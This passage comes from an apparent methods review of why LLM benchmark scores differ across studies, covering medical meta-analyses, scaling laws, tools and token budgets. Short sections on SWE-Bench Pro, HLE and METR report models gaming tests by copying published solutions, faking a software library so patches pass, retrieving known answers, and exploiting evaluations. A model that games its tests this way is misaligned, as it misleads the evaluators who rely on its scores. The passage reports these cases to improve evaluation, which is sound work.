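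Zhang and colleagues suggest that the reversal probably comes from one study of 422 unusually difficult cases, which tested only GPT-4. *Multimodal Performance of GPT-4 in Complex Ophthalmology Cases* (Mikhail, Milad and colleagues, 2025) gives GPT-4's accuracy in that earlier study as 47.9%. That is only 8 points below GPT-4's pooled accuracy of 55.9%, which is too small a gap to explain much of the reversal. The review used a random-effects model, which allows the true accuracy to differ between studies. When results vary this much, such a model gives a very large study only slightly more weight than a small one. Judging from the width of GPT-4's interval, the 422-case study had roughly 13% of the weight in its group. Removing it would raise GPT-4's pooled accuracy to about 57%, still well below 64.9%. The study would have needed more than half of the weight to explain the whole reversal.

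Images are a stronger candidate because GPT-3.5 worked only with text, so any test that included images could lower GPT-4's average but not GPT-3.5's. In the review, pooled accuracy was 0.619 for text-only evaluations and 0.407 for those with images, a difference of 21 points. Only three of the 28 evaluations included images. Even if all three were among GPT-4's nine evaluations, the formula gives 21 × 1/3, or about 7 points.

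However, the drop in accuracy from using images varies a great deal. When Mikhail and colleagues replaced the written descriptions of the figures in the 422 cases with the figures themselves, GPT-4's accuracy fell to 38.4%. It recovered to 49.3% when the model received both. The drop was much larger in *Evaluating multimodal ChatGPT for emergency decision-making of ocular trauma cases*. With written findings, GPT-4 Turbo diagnosed 94% of cases correctly in English and 98% in Chinese, compared with 88% and 81% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. With images alone, GPT-4 Turbo managed 33% and 27%. A review that compared GPT-3.5's text results with GPT-4's image results from this one study would put the older model more than 50 points ahead. If accuracy had dropped that much in the three image evaluations in Zhang and colleagues' review, images could account for about 22 of the 29 points. The review's own 21-point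 difference suggests a smaller effect, but that estimate is very uncertain because it is based on only three evaluations.

The amount of written information matters too. Ming and colleagues also ran their 104 cases with the patient's history but without the examination results. GPT-4 got 40.4% right and GPT-3.5 35.6%, so its lead shrank from 20 points to 5. This looks like an interaction in which only the stronger model benefits much from the extra information. GPT-4 without the examination results did about as well as GPT-3.5 with them.

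But the grading rule changed along with the information. Graders required an exact diagnosis only when the models had the examination results as well as the history. Under that rule, they marked "optic neuritis" wrong when the answer was "acute idiopathic optic neuritis". Of GPT-3.5's 63 errors under the strict rule, 22 were answers that lacked precision, compared with 5 of GPT-4's 42. Counting those answers as correct would give GPT-3.5 60.6% and GPT-4 64.4%, a lead of only 4 points. Some of the apparent interaction may therefore come from the grading. The same calculation suggests that stricter grading could shift a comparison between the two models by as much as 16 points.

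Results can differ even when the subject and prompt match. Madadi and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 got 59% of neuro-ophthalmology cases right. In *The Comparison of ChatGPT 3.5, Microsoft Bing, and Google Gemini*, Shukla, Mishra and colleagues (2024) asked it the same question, "What is the most probable diagnosis?", about ten cases in the same specialty, and it got four right. With so few cases, the difference could easily be due to chance.

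One model's advantage over another can also depend on the specialty. In *Evaluating the Artificial Intelligence Performance Growth in Ophthalmic Knowledge* (Jiao, Edupuganti and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 scored 75% overall and GPT-3.5 scored 46%. GPT-4 scored 100% in neuro-ophthalmology, compared with 38% for GPT-3.5, but did no better than GPT-3.5 in uveitis. The specialty groups were small, so the pattern is only suggestive. If it is real, the mix of specialties affects the overall gap between the models even when both answer the same questions.

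The 422 difficult cases are therefore a poor explanation on their own. Images probably contributed, and differences in case difficulty, written information and grading are each large enough to matter. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the methods varied too much for the pooled figures to guide clinical use or improvements to the models, and the comparisons on shared cases support that conclusion.

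### A second reversal, in dentistry

Dashti and colleagues' dental review makes it easier to see what went wrong because it lists every model's score on every set of questions. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 (or, in one study, a model labelled ChatGPT-3) both answered 20 of the sets. GPT-4 scored higher on 19 of them, with a median lead of about 13 points. The exception was a set of 15 diagnosis questions, where it trailed by 2 points.

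The choice of questions affected scores much more than the choice of model. Across question sets, GPT-3.5's scores ranged from 25% to 95%, and GPT-4's from about 26% to 94%. Comparing GPT-3.5's best result with GPT-4's worst would put the older model 69 points ahead. The pooled results didn't reverse the order of these two models, probably in part because many of the studies tested both.

The pooled accuracies do appear to reverse another pair, Microsoft Copilot and GPT-4. Copilot, a chatbot that uses OpenAI's models, ranks highest among the main products at 75%, just ahead of GPT-4 in ChatGPT at 73%. Dashti and colleagues attribute this slight lead to product features such as web search and default prompts. But only two rows in their list use the name Copilot (the others use the older name, Bing), and the statistics for the Copilot group fit a pool of just two results. GPT-4 answered the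 same questions in both of those studies and scored higher each time, with 90% against 87% and 76.8% against 72.6%. If we include the studies that call the product Bing, GPT-4 was ahead on seven of the eight sets that both answered. A simpler explanation for Copilot's lead is that its two results came from relatively easy sets. Its confidence interval, from 14% to 100%, is also too wide to justify ranking it first.

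### Conditions for a sound single-variable table

A table can safely group results by one variable if every other variable that affects the score is fixed, balanced or irrelevant.

Fixing a variable means giving it the same value in every run. Ming and colleagues did this when they gave both models the same 104 cases and the same prompts. Fixing tool share or case difficulty makes the difference in that variable zero, so the second term of the formula is also zero. The result applies only to the value the evaluator chose, because an interaction could make the gap larger or smaller at other values.

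Balancing means letting the variable differ between runs while keeping the same mix in every group. This also removes the second term, but the average depends on the mix if there is an interaction. With more than one variable, the evaluator needs the same mix of combinations in each group, because checking each variable separately may not be enough. Suppose half of the runs in each group have a terminal and half have a large budget, and the two always go together for large models and never do for small ones. The groups look balanced on both variables, but the comparison will be unfair if a terminal is most useful with a large budget.

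A variable is irrelevant if changing it wouldn't alter the scores. An average effect of zero isn't enough to show this. If tools raise large models' scores by 10 points and lower small models' scores by 10, the average effect is zero, but giving both sizes tools shifts the gap between them by 20 points in the large models' favor.

These conditions apply to the test's settings and tasks, and to model properties that the grouping variable doesn't affect. They don't apply to mediators. For example, an evaluator comparing model sizes should give every model the same terminal but shouldn't try to equalise how often each one uses it. If the results already exist and the conditions don't hold, the evaluator can report the groups separately or adjust for the differences statistically, provided that each group contains some runs in every condition.

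## How much do parameter count and training compute explain?

Larger models usually score higher. The evidence is strongest when one developer trains several sizes of model in the same way, and weaker when a comparison covers several developers or years.

### Sizes within one family

Researchers first measured the effect of size on loss, which is a model's error in predicting the next token. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, give a common form of the relationship, known as a scaling law:

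L(N, D) = a/N^α + b/D^β + e

N is the parameter count and D is the number of tokens in the training data. Researchers find the other values by training models of different sizes on different amounts of data and fitting the curve to their losses. The first term shrinks as the model grows, the second shrinks as the data grows, and *e* is the loss that remains however large both become. Enlarging a model without adding data therefore brings smaller and smaller gains.

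Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Training Llama 2 7B, an open-weight model with 7 billion parameters, on 2 trillion tokens took about 8.4 × 10²² FLOP.

A benchmark score can't go below 0% or above 100%, so researchers often relate compute to the log-odds of success rather than to the score itself. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the ratio of successes to failures. They are 0 at a success rate of 50%, 0.41 at 60% and 0.85 at 70%. Within a model family, each tenfold increase in compute adds roughly the same amount to the log-odds.

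Agent tests show the same upward trend within families, though less neatly. In *Herding CATs*, Agostino and D'Souza (2026) ran 22 models on 115 practical tasks, such as editing files, searching the web and delegating work to another agent. Every model ran in the same command-line harness on consumer hardware, with up to five retries and a limit of six minutes per task. The table shows the results for three of the nine families.

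| Family | Up to 1B | About 2B | 4B | 8B to 12B | 27B to 35B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 10% (0.8B) | 63% (2B) | 58% | 78% (9B) | 88% (35B) |
| Qwen3 | 4% (0.6B) | 28% (1.7B) | 73% | 65% (8B) | 81% (30B) |
| Gemma 3 | – | – | 26% | 58% (12B) | 57% (27B) |

Each row contains a drop, although Agostino and D'Souza write that scores always rise with size within a family. The largest drop is in Qwen3, where the 8B model solved nine fewer tasks than the 4B model. With only 115 tasks, a difference of nine could easily be chance, and the time limit may also have lowered the scores of larger models, which run more slowly on the same hardware. The rise from 4% to 81% across the whole family is far too large for either chance or the time limit to explain.

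In *Real-world performance of open-source large language models in diabetes diagnosis*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave open-weight models the hospital records of 11,329 Chinese patients with diabetes. Performance in the Qwen series rose with size up to 32 billion parameters and then fell slightly at 72 billion, so the researchers call about 32 billion the optimal size.

That conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports. The researchers used the 72B model through an outside company's interface but ran smaller models on their own machines, some in compressed formats, so the setup changed along with the size. The main task, identifying the type of diabetes, also left little room for a larger model to do better. Always answering "type 2" would have been right for 90.5% of the patients in that test, and the best model reached 95.2%. The peak may mean only that 32 billion parameters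 were enough for these records.

### From one family to many

The constants in a scaling law differ between model families because developers use different data and training methods, so a curve fitted to one family may not predict another. Most open families also contain only three to five sizes, which is too few for a reliable curve. Ruan and colleagues therefore combined 77 existing models from 21 families, including general models such as Llama 2, models trained mainly on code, and models trained on synthetic text.

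They assumed that a few underlying capabilities account for a model's scores on many benchmarks, and that families differ only in how efficiently they turn compute into those capabilities. For a model *m* in family *f*, they write

capability of *m* = θ_f × log(compute of *m*) + ν_f.

θ_f is how much capability the family gains from each increase in log compute, and ν_f is its starting level. To measure capability, they used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combinations of scores that vary most between models. The first combination was close to an average of all the benchmarks and accounted for nearly 80% of the variation. The first three together accounted for about 97%.

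Within families whose models shared a training recipe, the first measure rose almost in a straight line with log compute, and the line accounted for more than 90% of the variation (R² above 0.9). A single family could easily show this by chance, since three unrelated random values would give an R² that high about a fifth of the time, but chance is a poor explanation when the pattern appears in family after family.

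Compute did much worse as a common scale for all families. In one test, Ruan and colleagues fitted curves to models with no more training compute than Llama 2 7B and used the curves to predict the scores of larger models. The capability measures predicted those scores much more accurately than training compute did. They suggest this is probably because the same amount of compute produces different amounts of capability in different families.

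The capability measures come from other benchmark results, so their success isn't itself evidence that compute explains scores. An observational scaling law can predict a model's results on a new test from its results on old ones. To predict the effect of more compute, a researcher still needs the model family's own values of θ_f and ν_f.

Maia Polo, Somerstep and colleagues (2024), in *Sloth*, reduced the amount of information needed for each family. They model each skill as

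skill = family term + β₁ log *s* + β₂ log *t* + β₃ (log *s* × log *t*),

where *s* is the parameter count and *t* is the number of training tokens. The three β values are the same for every family. The family term absorbs everything else about a family, such as the quality of its data and any further training after the main run, and a researcher can estimate it from a single tested model.

Sloth also uses model size and the amount of training data as separate inputs, so it can predict different scores for two models in the same family that were trained with the same compute. For example, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 2 trillion tokens uses the same compute as a 14-billion-parameter model trained on 1 trillion, and a law based only on compute would predict the same score for both.

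The two approaches differ on whether model families gain equally from scale. Ruan and colleagues give each family its own slope, so the gap between two families can widen or narrow as models grow. In Sloth, the gap in each skill stays the same at every size if the models are trained on the same amount of data. Sloth's simpler assumption makes it possible to predict the performance of a family's larger models from one small model, but the predictions will be wrong if a developer's method works better at some scales than at others.

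### Models of the same size

Differences between model families can be very large. *HEPTOOLBENCH 1.2* (Singh and Vempati, 2026) tested 42 deployments, each a model version reached through a particular server, on 28 tasks involving particle physics software. The models had to produce commands, settings and similar output that a program could check. Each model gave one response per task and had no tools.

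For the 34 deployments with a published parameter count, the rank correlation between size and mean score was 0.737, where 1 means the two rankings match exactly. Squaring it gives 0.54, so the ranking by size accounts for a little over half of the variation in the ranking by score. The correlation is this high partly because the sizes vary so widely, with the largest model having 2,500 times as many parameters as the smallest. Size would probably be a weaker guide for choosing between models of 10 and 30 billion parameters.

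Qwen3 14B scored 0.815 and Phi-4 Reasoning Plus scored 0.336, although both have 14 billion parameters. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap, because the mean score of another model, Llama 3.3 70B, varied only between 0.770 and 0.796 over five repeat runs.

Formatting accounts for some of the difference. For five of the requests, Singh and Vempati compared having the models write the software's own commands with having them fill in named fields that a program then converted into commands. Using fields raised the average score across all deployments from 0.418 to 0.902, but Phi-4 Reasoning Plus's score fell from 0.309 to 0.080, and three of its five responses contained no readable set of fields. A physicist who needs working commands can't use such responses, but they are weak evidence of how much physics a 14-billion-parameter model can handle.

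Agostino and D'Souza's results have a similar spread. At 4 billion parameters, Qwen3 solved 73% of the tasks and Gemma 3 solved 26%. The 4B Qwen3 model also beat the largest Gemma 3 model, which has nearly seven times as many parameters. Both families came out in 2025, so age does not explain the gap. Agostino and D'Souza credit the amount and quality of training in tool use. That is plausible, but they compared finished models and did not vary the training, so other differences between the families could have contributed.

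They also found that a model's average number of tool calls correlated with its score at about 0.7, more strongly than its average time (0.3) or number of attempts (0.5). This doesn't mean that a model would score higher if it made more calls. *Toward Agentic SysAdmin* (Frigo, Saladino and colleagues, 2026) compared runs of the same model and found that failed runs contained more tool calls than successful ones for six of the eight models that used their tools regularly. Both findings can be true because stronger models can keep using tools through a long task, so they make more calls on average, while any one model makes more calls when it gets stuck.

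Frigo and colleagues tested ten models on questions about simulated computer networks, such as which devices share a subnet and what route a message takes. They combined each model with four harnesses, ten questions and six networks, and repeated every combination ten times, for 24,000 runs. Ministral 3, with 14 billion parameters, and Kimi K2.5, with a trillion, each answered 88% of the questions correctly in its best harness.

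The tie depends on the harness. Ministral 3 scored 88% with a harness that let it plan, read configuration files through tools and check whether it had enough information. It scored 43% with the simplest harness, which put all the files into one prompt, while Kimi K2.5 scored at least 80% with all four harnesses. The models also differed on the hardest question, which asked for a list of every subnet without duplicates. Kimi K2.5 answered it correctly 80% of the time, compared with 63% for Ministral 3. Both models were close to perfect on many of the other questions, which limited how far the larger model could lead in the overall score.

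Model age may explain some of the spread in scores in this study. Gemma 4 E4B, from 2026, and Llama 3.1 8B, from 2024, both have 8.0 billion parameters in total, but in the simplest harness Gemma scored 57% and Llama scored 34%.

### Total, active and distilled parameters

Comparisons between large and small models also depend on whether people count total or active parameters. Kimi K2.5 is a mixture-of-experts model with a trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active for each token. It has about 72 times as many total parameters as Ministral 3 but only 2.3 times as many active ones, so the tie between them is much less surprising by active count.

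Ranking models by total parameters can give a different order from ranking them by active parameters. In Singh and Vempati's cohort, Mistral Large 3 has 675 billion parameters in total and 41 billion active, while Devstral 2 uses all of its 123 billion for every token.

Singh and Vempati explain that the total parameter count is a better guide to the memory a model needs, while the active count is a better guide to the computation for each token. A firm that has to fit a model on its own machines therefore needs the total count. The active count matters more for running costs and should be used to calculate training compute. Neither count measures ability, so a table that uses size to explain scores should give both.

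Distillation makes a model's size and compute harder to interpret. In distillation, a developer trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. The smaller model benefits from the compute that went into the larger model, but its own training total doesn't include that compute.

Yang and colleagues compared DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, with a distilled version that has 32 billion. The larger model was marginally ahead overall, and its average was slightly lower with English prompts. The researchers take this as a sign that distillation can make small models competitive.

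Another comparison by Yang and colleagues suggests a different explanation. DeepSeek made the distilled models by further training Qwen models, and the researchers also tested ordinary Qwen2.5 models of the same sizes. The ordinary and distilled models scored about the same at 14 and 32 billion parameters, but the distilled model did substantially worse at 7 billion. A 32-billion-parameter model was nearly as good as DeepSeek-R1 on these tasks with or without distillation.

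### Size against release date

Developers improve their data and training methods over time, so a newer model can outperform an older one of the same size. If the larger models in a table are also newer, release date confounds the effect of size. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), from the research group MIT FutureTech, provides unusually detailed evidence on the effects of size and release date.

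Mertens and colleagues tested 41 models released between June 2023 and August 2025 on 12,078 examples of work tasks. The tasks came from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, and covered jobs from management to food preparation. Five of the models answered each example, and a worker with at least six months' experience in the occupation rated the five answers without being told that AI had written them. This produced 60,845 ratings on a scale from 1 to 9. They counted a rating of 7 or more as a success, meaning that a manager would accept the answer without edits. By that standard, 60% of the answers succeeded.

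The workers also estimated how long a person would need for each task. Mertens and colleagues then fitted the equation

log-odds of success = α + β × log₁₀(task duration).

The slope β is the change in the log-odds of success when a task takes ten times as long. Across all models it was −0.27. At that slope, a success rate of 60% would fall to about 53% on tasks ten times as long.

The slope was −0.32 for models with more than 100 billion parameters and −0.23 for smaller models. The large models did better at every common duration, but their lead was largest on short tasks. In the fitted curves, it falls from about 10 percentage points on a ten-minute task to 6 points on a 1,000-minute task (about 17 hours).

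Models from 2025 led models from 2023 and 2024 by 8 to 9 points on both short and long tasks. The two groups' curves are almost parallel, with slopes of −0.27 for the newer models and −0.28 for the older ones.

These comparisons still mix size with age. Of the 20 large models, 14 came out in 2025, compared with 11 of the 21 small ones. Mertens and colleagues therefore also fitted a joint regression, which estimates the effect of size among models from the same period and the effect of period among models in the same size class. With *x* as the base-10 logarithm of the task's duration in minutes, the result is

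log-odds = 0.636 − 0.242*x* + (0.480 − 0.097*x*) if large + (0.247 + 0.028*x*) if from 2025.

The table below converts this equation into success rates.

| Human time for the task | Small, 2023–24 | Large, 2023–24 | Small, 2025 | Large, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 60% | 69% | 66% | 74% |
| 100 minutes | 54% | 61% | 61% | 68% |
| 1,000 minutes | 48% | 52% | 56% | 61% |

Model size makes more difference than release period on ten-minute tasks, but less on the longest ones. The two effects are equal for tasks of a little over an hour, though the estimates are too uncertain to give an exact length. Adjusting for model age shrinks the size effect on a 100-minute task from 0.35 to 0.29 on the log-odds scale.

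Mertens and colleagues suggest that long tasks may require extra training in how to combine shorter steps, which more parameters alone don't provide. The regression can't test this because release date stands in for everything developers changed between the two periods, including data, training methods and how much models reason before answering.

Size class and release period don't help much in predicting whether a particular answer will succeed. The regressions report a pseudo-R², a rough measure of how much better an equation fits than one with no variables, where 0 means no better. It is 0.005 with task duration alone, 0.014 with size class and release period added, and 0.015 with duration and the exact release date but not size. Low values are normal when many different people give yes-or-no ratings, and a variable can shift the average by several points while leaving most of the variation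 between individual answers unexplained.

The size classes are also uncertain. Mertens and colleagues classify models by total parameters, so GPT-OSS-120B counts as large and GPT-OSS-20B as small, although they have only 5.1 billion and 3.6 billion active parameters per token, respectively. A bigger problem is that 21 of the 41 models are proprietary. The study sorts these by estimated size but lists only their classes, not the estimates. For example, it classes o4-mini as large and GPT-5-mini as small.

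When choosing which models to test, Mertens and colleagues also used a category called "big", which could include models of undisclosed size if they were "frontier-class". If reputation also influenced the size estimates, part of the apparent effect of size came from how the models were classified. A separate analysis of the 20 open-weight models would show how much the result depends on the estimates.

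The study also doesn't cover agents, because the model couldn't open a file, run a program or ask a question. Each task, whether it would take a person ten minutes or two days, had to fit into a description of about 150 words that contained all the necessary information. The model then gave a single answer of at most 700 words.

This may help explain why success fell so slowly with duration. Mertens and colleagues compare their slope of −0.27 with −1.08 in METR's data on software and research tasks. A slope of −1.08 would lower the success rate from 60% to 34% when a task takes ten times as long. They found it unlikely that very short tasks or errors in the time estimates explain the difference, so the nature of the tasks is a more probable reason. The word limit seems to have mattered less, since 84% of the answers were under 600 words. The effect of model size on long tasks could be quite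 different in an agent's run, where an early mistake can spoil later steps.

Release date has an advantage over training compute as a variable because it is almost always public, while compute is often an outside estimate. Compute also doesn't always rise from one release to the next. In September 2025, Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 had used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released earlier that year. If that is right, a table sorted by training compute would rank GPT-4.5 above GPT-5.

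To predict an untested model's score, evaluators should therefore start with the score of a tested model from the same family and generation and adjust for the difference in size. A model several times larger will probably score higher, but when two models are close in size, the smaller one can easily score higher. For a new family, even one model's score is more informative than a parameter count because it gives some idea of how well the developer's methods work. A curve of score against size fitted to 2024 models will probably underestimate the scores of 2026 models.

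## How much does the same model gain from tools and a larger budget?

When an evaluator retests the same model with a web browser or ten times as many tokens, differences in training can't explain the change in score. These changes range from very large gains to losses.

### The same exam with and without tools

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is a set of 2,500 expert-level questions from many subjects, some with images. Developers often publish scores on it both with and without tools. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored 56.8% without tools and 64.7% with them, according to *Humanity's Last Exam*, a digest of Anthropic's model card. LLM Reference's *HLE With Tools* reproduces DeepSeek's own figures for DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813, which scored 42.7% without tools and 60.0% with them.

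The DeepSeek model gained more from tools than Mythos Preview did, partly because it started with more wrong answers. Tools also removed a larger share of its errors, 30% (17.3 of 57.3 points) compared with 18% (7.9 of 43.2) for Mythos Preview. The gap between the two models shrank from 14.1 points to 4.7. However, each developer ran its own test, and DeepSeek's card doesn't describe the tools, so the difference may come from the setups as much as from the models.

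Tools replace particular skills. On HLE, a model can search the web instead of recalling a fact, and run code instead of writing out a calculation step by step. According to Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* (2026), HLE's creators wanted questions with clear answers that nobody could find by a quick internet search. Search should therefore mostly supply facts that the model still has to combine. In research mathematics, a proof assistant such as Lean can check each step of an argument so the model doesn't have to. *Detecting Scaling Factors Beyond the Model* warns that this makes it hard to tell whether a new result comes from a better model or a better environment.

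A "with tools" score can also reflect more than tool access. Anthropic's setup for Mythos Preview included web search, page fetching and code execution, but it also condensed the model's context every 50,000 tokens and let a run continue to 3 million tokens. The 7.9-point gain reflects the combined effect of the tools, the context condensing and the larger token budget.

### Which models gain most from ready-made tools?

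Large web applications often consist of many small programs, called microservices, and a fault in one can cause errors in others. Root cause analysis (RCA) means tracing those errors to their source. In *Rethinking Tool Design for Agentic RCA*, Luo, Gao and colleagues (2026) gave four Qwen models 375 failures from three applications. For each failure, the model had to rank the microservices most likely to be the source and name one of five fault types, such as a memory fault or a network delay.

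The researchers built 24 tools at three levels. Level 1 retrieves measurements, level 2 analyses them (for example, by detecting anomalies), and level 3 returns diagnostic results such as a ranked list of suspects. The reference setting gave the model the same data and a Python interface instead of these tools, so the model had to program its own analysis. The table shows how often each model ranked the correct service first.

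| Model | Python only | Level 1 | Levels 1–2 | Levels 1–3 | Best toolset against Python, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 14.8% | 29.3% | 59.6% | 45.7% | +44.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 39.6% | 45.2% | 49.9% | 54.0% | +14.4 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 35.6% | 45.0% | 63.9% | 69.2% | +33.6 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 85.4% | 52.7% | 64.0% | 78.0% | −7.4 |

The smallest model gained the most and the strongest lost accuracy, but the gain doesn't fall steadily with size. The 235B model gained more than twice as much as the 32B model, and with all three levels it gained slightly more than the 8B model (33.6 points against 30.9). The study doesn't give the size of Qwen3.7-Plus, a newer proprietary model, so readers can't separate the effect of size from that of age in its row.

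Much of the 8B model's gain probably comes from no longer having to program. It failed to return a valid diagnosis in 22% of cases with Python alone, but in only about 4% with level 1. Qwen3.7-Plus could already write a good analysis, and it did worse when the ready-made tools replaced its Python interface. The study doesn't show how it would do with both.

The tools also change which model scores higher, so comparing these models by size can lead to opposite conclusions depending on the tool setting. The 32B model beats the 8B model by 25 points with Python alone but trails it by 10 points with levels 1 and 2.

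The 8B model's accuracy fell by 14 points when level 3 tools were added. It used one of those tools in only 0.8% of its runs, so bad advice from them can't explain the drop. Luo and colleagues found that the longer list of options disrupted the model's own search: its runs were longer and contained more malformed tool calls. Most of the drop occurred in one of the three applications, where accuracy fell by 34 points, so the overall drop may not be typical.

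On the second task, naming the fault type, stronger models gained more from the same tools. Adding level 2 to level 1 raised accuracy by 4.3 points for the 8B model, 4.9 for the 32B, 15.0 for the 235B and 23.0 for Qwen3.7-Plus. Even with its best toolset, the 8B model was right only 28.7% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing among five equally common types. A plausible explanation is that level 2 can point fairly directly to a suspicious service, while identifying the fault type takes more interpretation. Whether small or large models gain more from tools therefore depends on how much work the tools leave to the model.

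### Errors that tools introduce

Tools can lower the score on questions that a model already answers well. *AlphaDiana* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared direct answering, where the model gives one response without tools, with agentic execution in three harnesses. Qwen3.5-27B did worse with every harness on all five question-answering benchmarks, but one of the harnesses, ZeroClaw, raised the scores of Gemma-4-31B-IT on all five.

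The totals hide changes in both directions. The table compares Qwen's answers to the 198 questions of GPQA-Diamond with its direct answers.

| Setup | Correct | Newly correct | Newly wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answering | 159 (80.3%) | – | – |
| ZeroClaw | 154 (77.8%) | 13 | 18 |
| OpenCode | 145 (73.2%) | 10 | 24 |
| OpenClaw | 131 (66.2%) | 8 | 36 |

The model answered each question only once per setup, and some answers would have changed even if Zhou and colleagues had just repeated the direct test. Chance could easily account for ZeroClaw's net loss of five questions, but not for OpenClaw's loss of 28. At least one of the four setups got 175 questions right, but some of the increase over 159 must come from having four attempts. Four direct attempts would be a fairer comparison.

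Zhou and colleagues had a language model label the errors in 2,857 incorrect attempts by the three models they tested. Several of the labels apply mainly to systems with tools, which can choose an unsuitable tool, make a call that fails, misread the output, rely on a poor source, or respond to an error message without fixing the problem. On a version of HLE with checkable answers, budget exhaustion appeared in 13.0% of OpenCode's labelled failures and in none of ZeroClaw's. The labelled errors occurred during failed attempts but didn't necessarily cause the failures.

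Luo and colleagues traced one such error more closely. With only level 3 tools, Qwen3.7-Plus identified the right service 82.8% of the time. Adding level 2 tools lowered this to 78.2%, although the level 3 tools kept recommending the same suspects. The model abandoned a correct recommendation in 4.2% of runs with level 3 tools alone, and in 9.3% when level 2 tools supplied competing evidence.

Direct answering differs from a harness in more than tools, so Zhou and colleagues also tested two models on two benchmarks with the harness kept and only the tool descriptions and related instructions removed. Removing them lowered average accuracy in three of four cases with ZeroClaw but raised it in three of four with OpenCode. The clearest rise was for Kimi K2.6 in OpenCode, which made four attempts at each of 30 competition mathematics problems. Without tools, its correct attempts rose from 104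 to 116 out of 120, but the number of problems it solved at least once fell from 30 to 29. Tools seem to have made the system less consistent, and one extra problem is too small a difference to show that they let it solve more problems.

### Network access

A model with internet access can pass a coding test by finding a published fix instead of writing one. SWE-Bench Pro is a coding benchmark with 731 public tasks taken from real software projects. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) revised it in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* after a frontier model copied the published solution word for word from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. When they blocked GitHub, the model still solved only 237 of those tasks.

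The other 114 make up about a third of the copied solutions and 16% of the whole benchmark. The model could apparently solve the other two-thirds of the copied problems without help, so copying a solution doesn't prove that a model couldn't have written one. A few of the 114 may also have failed on the second run by chance. Chance probably played a small part, because in a separate revision that Dan and colleagues describe, blocking the leaks turned 186 of one model's passes into failures and only 15 of its failures into passes.

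In the revised benchmark, the agent's workspace can reach only the server that runs the model. This restriction led some agents to build a fake version of a required software library they couldn't download, and their patch then passed the tests in their own workspace. Dan and colleagues catch most of these cases by applying the patch to a clean copy of the project and running the tests there.

Blocking the network also removes access to documentation that a programmer would normally consult, so the score without network access may understate how useful the system would be at work. And it can't stop a model from recalling a fix from its training data, since the projects and their fixes are older than the models.

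The HLE runs with tools include search, so Anthropic couldn't prevent cheating by disconnecting the model from the internet. Instead, it blocked sites known to discuss the questions, had another model review the transcripts, and marked confirmed cases of retrieved answers as wrong. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic (2026) lowered the score with tools from 53.1% to 53.0% after better detection flagged three more cases of cheating. AI Stats' *humanitys last exam* still lists 53.1%.

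### A larger token budget

A larger budget can raise a score even when the model, tools and harness stay the same, so budget should be treated separately. OpenAI cites tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) in which agents attack a simulated computer network. Raising the token limit from 10 million to 100 million improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still climbing at 100 million. If that figure is a relative increase, an agent that completed 10 steps of an attack with the smaller budget could complete about 16 with the larger one.

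AISI researchers have since measured the effect on a wider range of tasks. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) ran six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on five benchmarks, with budget limits well above the usual ones. They compared the score at a typical published budget with the score at their own limit. The last column below shows the average gain for each tenfold increase in budget, which is the total gain divided by the base-10 logarithm of the budget ratio.

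| Benchmark | Typical budget, in tokens | Tested limit | Average gain, in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLE, expert questions | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6 |
| FrontierMath, advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 12 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, command-line work | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, software repair | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1 |
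| HealthBench (Hard), medical advice | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The last column suggests that models have room to improve on Terminal-Bench beyond typical budgets, although McFadyen and colleagues conclude that there is little. The gain was small mainly because they raised the budget by only 37%, and relative to its size, that increase helped more than the one on HLE. Their analysis of the curves also found that all six models were still improving on Terminal-Bench at the limit. HealthBench is a much better example of a test where extra tokens hardly matter. The FrontierMath estimate is the least certain because it rests on only 12 problems.

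The models gained about 12 points on HLE in this experiment without search or code tools, so some of the gain that developers report from tools could come from a longer run. But the two gains aren't directly comparable. McFadyen and colleagues let a model submit many answers and counted the run as a success if any of them was correct. In half of the runs, they told the model whether each answer was right. The HLE gain was 15.5 points with that feedback and 8.3 without it. Someone who needs a single final answer would probably see a smaller gain than either.

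An evaluator can also use the same number of tokens for one long run or several short ones. Splitting the budget worked best on HLE and HealthBench, where each attempt is self-contained, and worst on tasks where the system has to build on earlier work in a terminal or codebase.

### Why a rising score is a lower bound

Let S(B) be the share of runs that have produced a correct answer by the time they have used B tokens. Once a run has succeeded under this scoring rule, more tokens can't undo the success, so S can only stay level or rise:

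S(10 million) ≤ S(100 million) ≤ S(any larger budget).

The score at 100 million tokens is a minimum for what the same system would achieve with a larger budget. If the score levelled off well before that point, it is probably close to the system's limit. If it was still rising, the limit could be slightly or much higher, and the test results don't show which. In the AISI tests, an evaluator who stopped at 10 million tokens and treated the result as a ceiling would have set that ceiling far too low.

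The inequality depends on giving credit for any correct submission. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last submission, solve rates fell on most benchmarks. On HealthBench, models often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one, so a longer run can lower the final answer's score.

A score is also a lower bound on a model's capability only if the successes are genuine. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take people about 13 hours. OpenAI reports that the estimate fell to about 6 hours after reviewers removed successes in which the model had exploited the test. Even when a score stops rising with a larger token budget, another harness might make better use of the same tokens.

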